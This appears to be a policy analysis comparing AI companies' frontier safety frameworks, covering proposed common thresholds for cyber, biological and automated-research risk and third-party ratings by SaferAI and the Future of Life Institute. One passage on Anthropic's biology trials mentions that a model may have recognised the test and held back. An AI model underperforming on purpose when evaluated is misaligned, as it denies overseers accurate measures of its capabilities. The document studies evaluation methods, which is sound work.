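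They rightly call the figure illustrative. They chose most of the inputs themselves, and the 60% comes from the simulated network, which had no active defenders. When they instead multiply estimated success rates for each stage of such an attack, they get about 8%. They also leave out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

About $50 billion of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. The total is therefore a poor measure of the advanced hacking that OpenAI's thresholds describe.

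Anterola and colleagues use a threshold of $1 billion a year, borrowed from SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a total for a year's attacks, most of them small. Since they put the baseline for cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, a model exceeds the threshold if it increases cybercrime by 0.2%. Their finding that public access would exceed the threshold is therefore robust, but only because the threshold is low. They estimate that giving access only to vetted customers would add $0.32 billion, but that depends on guesses rather than measurements of how well vetting keeps criminals out.

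Their proposed minimum threshold, which does not rely on the dollar figures, would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack at all, using 100 million tokens and a fixed set-up. No model had done so before 2026. Models succeed more often when they can produce more text, so without a set token limit, a developer could stay below the threshold by testing with fewer tokens.

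The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the chosen method, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the rule protects against luck less than intended. Requiring the lower end to be at least, say, 5% could fix this. The proposal still has the great advantage that an outside body can run the test and get the same kind of answer for every company.

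### Why the method fails for biology

The companies word their thresholds more similarly for biology than for cybersecurity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a lower threshold that concerns people with limited expertise or resources. Anterola and colleagues read all three as describing roughly the same danger, but they still could not derive a usable minimum.

Their calculation divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of completing the other five stages. The overall chance of success is 0.5%, and perfect planning would raise it only to 1%. A chatbot that helps greatly with planning may therefore add little risk if the laboratory work remains very hard, but it may add a lot if AI tools or automated laboratories make that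 work easier too.

Nobody has good figures for the later stages. Cybersecurity researchers can check their estimates against breach reports and simulated networks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that biosecurity researchers have almost nothing to check theirs against. Many tests focus on written knowledge, and leading models already score near the maximum on some of them. Anterola and colleagues found no widely accepted test that covered the whole process and still distinguished between the best models.

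In Anthropic's trials with experts, help from Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 1.82, and help from Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the differences could be chance. A model may also have recognised the test and held back, a growing problem that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes. Even if every developer used the same test, a model that could recognise it might get a misleading score.

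Even when two companies word their thresholds alike, outsiders can learn little from comparing them if a company cannot confidently apply its own wording. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently judge whether a model passed its lower chemical and biological threshold. It also wrote that, on a literal reading of its higher threshold, many models already gave significant help, and that it would probably revise the text.

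Anterola and colleagues say that setting a minimum threshold for biology would require a panel of specialists to estimate how much AI helps at each of the hardest stages. The threshold would apply if a cautious calculation showed, for example, that AI doubled the overall chance of success. Nobody has yet produced those estimates.

### A common threshold for automated research

For automated AI research, where no single kind of attack connects the ability to the harm, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring how fast a company progresses. The company would cross the threshold if AI made its progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

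OpenAI's framework refers to making a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for "several months". Anthropic's threshold, in its April wording, was double the normal rate, which the company explained as two years of progress in one. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can be equivalent. A year at double speed yields 12 extra months of progress, and so do three months at five times the normal speed. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which could fit either.

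To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They apply the rule to Mythos, which scored 161. Anthropic's most recent leading model at least three months older came 134 days earlier and scored 145, so the rate of progress was about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. The calculation relies on Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses a different selection of tests from Epoch's, so the score would not be comparable with one that another company took from Epoch.

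The index also cannot show why progress sped up, because extra computing power would raise it too. A company could delay a release to keep its measured rate of progress down, although an auditor with internal access could catch this.

A more serious problem is that the rule would have applied too late for Anthropic. The company has already declared its own threshold met, although even METR's highest estimate put its progress at only three times the earlier rate. A common minimum has to be loose enough for every company to accept, so if it replaced the companies' own rules, the most cautious company's rule would be dropped first.

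### Scoring the frameworks against a shared list

Outside researchers can compare developers by scoring every framework against the same criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, did this for all twelve frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, it gave a score, reasons and supporting quotations, so a company that disagrees with a score can see which text the researchers relied on.

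Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

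The last two columns are more useful than the ranking because they separate what companies have declined to adopt from what nobody yet does well. Governance has the largest gap. Companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI developers could copy them now, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Setting risk limits is harder. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Anterola and colleagues would need stated, measurable limits to put the companies on one scale.

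The researchers acknowledge that they checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were, that companies may not do what their documents describe, and that scoring involves judgement. The benchmark may also be harsh, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, so Anthropic's low score may reflect the benchmark as much as the company. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so the 34% does not describe its current framework.

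### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess conduct as well. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade.

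| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |
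| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The grades are meant to be absolute, so a company cannot do well just because its rivals are worse. The reviewers could also respond to changes that a list of elements would not show. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that they criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. The reviewers also concluded that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions, although METR had counted xAI among the nine companies with thresholds.

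Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or is an average of widely different grades. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 on the underlying scale, where an A is worth 4, and that difference is surely too small to be meaningful.

The Index also draws on the work of SaferAI, which supplied the indicators for the safety-framework area and shared its underlying evidence, though the institute's reviewers did the grading. Because of this overlap, the fact that the Index and the SaferAI study both put Anthropic first is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent assessments would be.

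### Safer conduct or fuller documents

SaferAI's scores are designed to measure documents. The Future of Life Institute's Index covers more than documents, but it depends heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says it cannot assess how well companies protect model weights, because they publish so little about it.

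Anthropic did not disclose the 11-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers until August. The gap must have begun long before the Index stopped collecting evidence in June, but the reviewers could not have known about it when they ranked the company first. A company that discloses such a lapse might get a lower grade than if it had kept quiet.

Some indicators give companies credit for cooperation or opinions more than for safe practice. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. xAI had answered previous surveys but not this one, and its overall grade fell from D to F, though the reviewers also had more substantial complaints.

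The "current harms" area comes closest to measuring results, since it includes models' scores on outside safety tests and companies' records of serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead there too, so fuller documents and better results go together at the top of the table, but not lower down. Meta ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms but above both overall, because it did better in areas that depend more on what a company publishes. The two Chinese companies have published no frameworks and operate under a system that relies less on public documents. The institute explained this system to its reviewers to make the grading fairer.

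We can therefore be fairly confident that fuller documents get higher ratings, but much less confident that the highest-rated company is the safest. The ratings are still useful because a company that leaves out a subject usually gets a low score for it, which puts some pressure on companies to disclose. But a company can raise its score more easily by adding a paragraph than by building a safeguard. To find out whether companies with high scores behave more safely, researchers would need a public record of incidents that does not depend on the companies' own disclosures, like the emissions data King and Lenox used for the chemical industry.

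### Separate scales or a common minimum

Developers have legitimate reasons for using their own scales, because their products carry different risks. A company that releases its model's weights cannot later withdraw access, while one that sells access through its own servers can monitor and block users. NVIDIA's framework ties its risk categories partly to a model's intended use, which makes less sense for a general chatbot.

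Scientific uncertainty is another good reason for companies to set different thresholds, especially in biology. If the twelve companies had agreed in 2023 on a written test of biological knowledge as a common threshold, leading models would soon have passed it, but this would have revealed little about whether a novice could make a weapon with their help. Separate approaches let companies find out which tests work and prevent one badly chosen threshold from misleading the whole industry.

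A more self-serving reason for a company to use its own scale is that it makes the company harder to rank. If its threshold is unlike anyone else's, outsiders can't easily disprove its claim to be as careful as its rivals. There is little direct evidence that developers design their scales for this purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both let the AI Security Institute run the same simulated attack on their models, and OpenAI published the result in GPT-5.5's system card, which a company determined to avoid comparison would not have done.

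Developers can also make comparison harder without meaning to. ailabwatch points out that OpenAI's framework gives almost no detail about the tests themselves, so readers have to look in system cards, where the same name may refer to different tests. For example, CyberGym measures whether a model can exploit real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite a best score of about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks, and 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own set-up. Both figures are correct, but comparing them doesn't show which model is better at hacking.

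The main argument for a common minimum is that if one company adopts a loose threshold and still claims to be as careful as the others, those with stricter thresholds come under commercial pressure to relax them. A shared minimum would limit how far they could go and leave each company free to be stricter. Current law does not provide one. The EU code requires companies to use measurable levels of risk, including at least one their model has not reached, but it lets each company define them, as California does.

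The drawback is that companies may treat the minimum as sufficient. A developer whose research had sped up threefold could point out that this speedup was well below the proposed fivefold limit, even if Anthropic's stricter rule would have applied months earlier.

Companies could use the same measurements without adopting the same thresholds, which would remove much of the difficulty in comparing them. Each could publish its results on the same independently run cyber test, with the same token budget and number of attempts, and still decide for itself what score would require stronger safeguards. Readers would then see when two companies responded differently to the same result, and could ask each of them why. Biology has no equivalent test yet, so developers who want to be comparable would first have to help pay for one.
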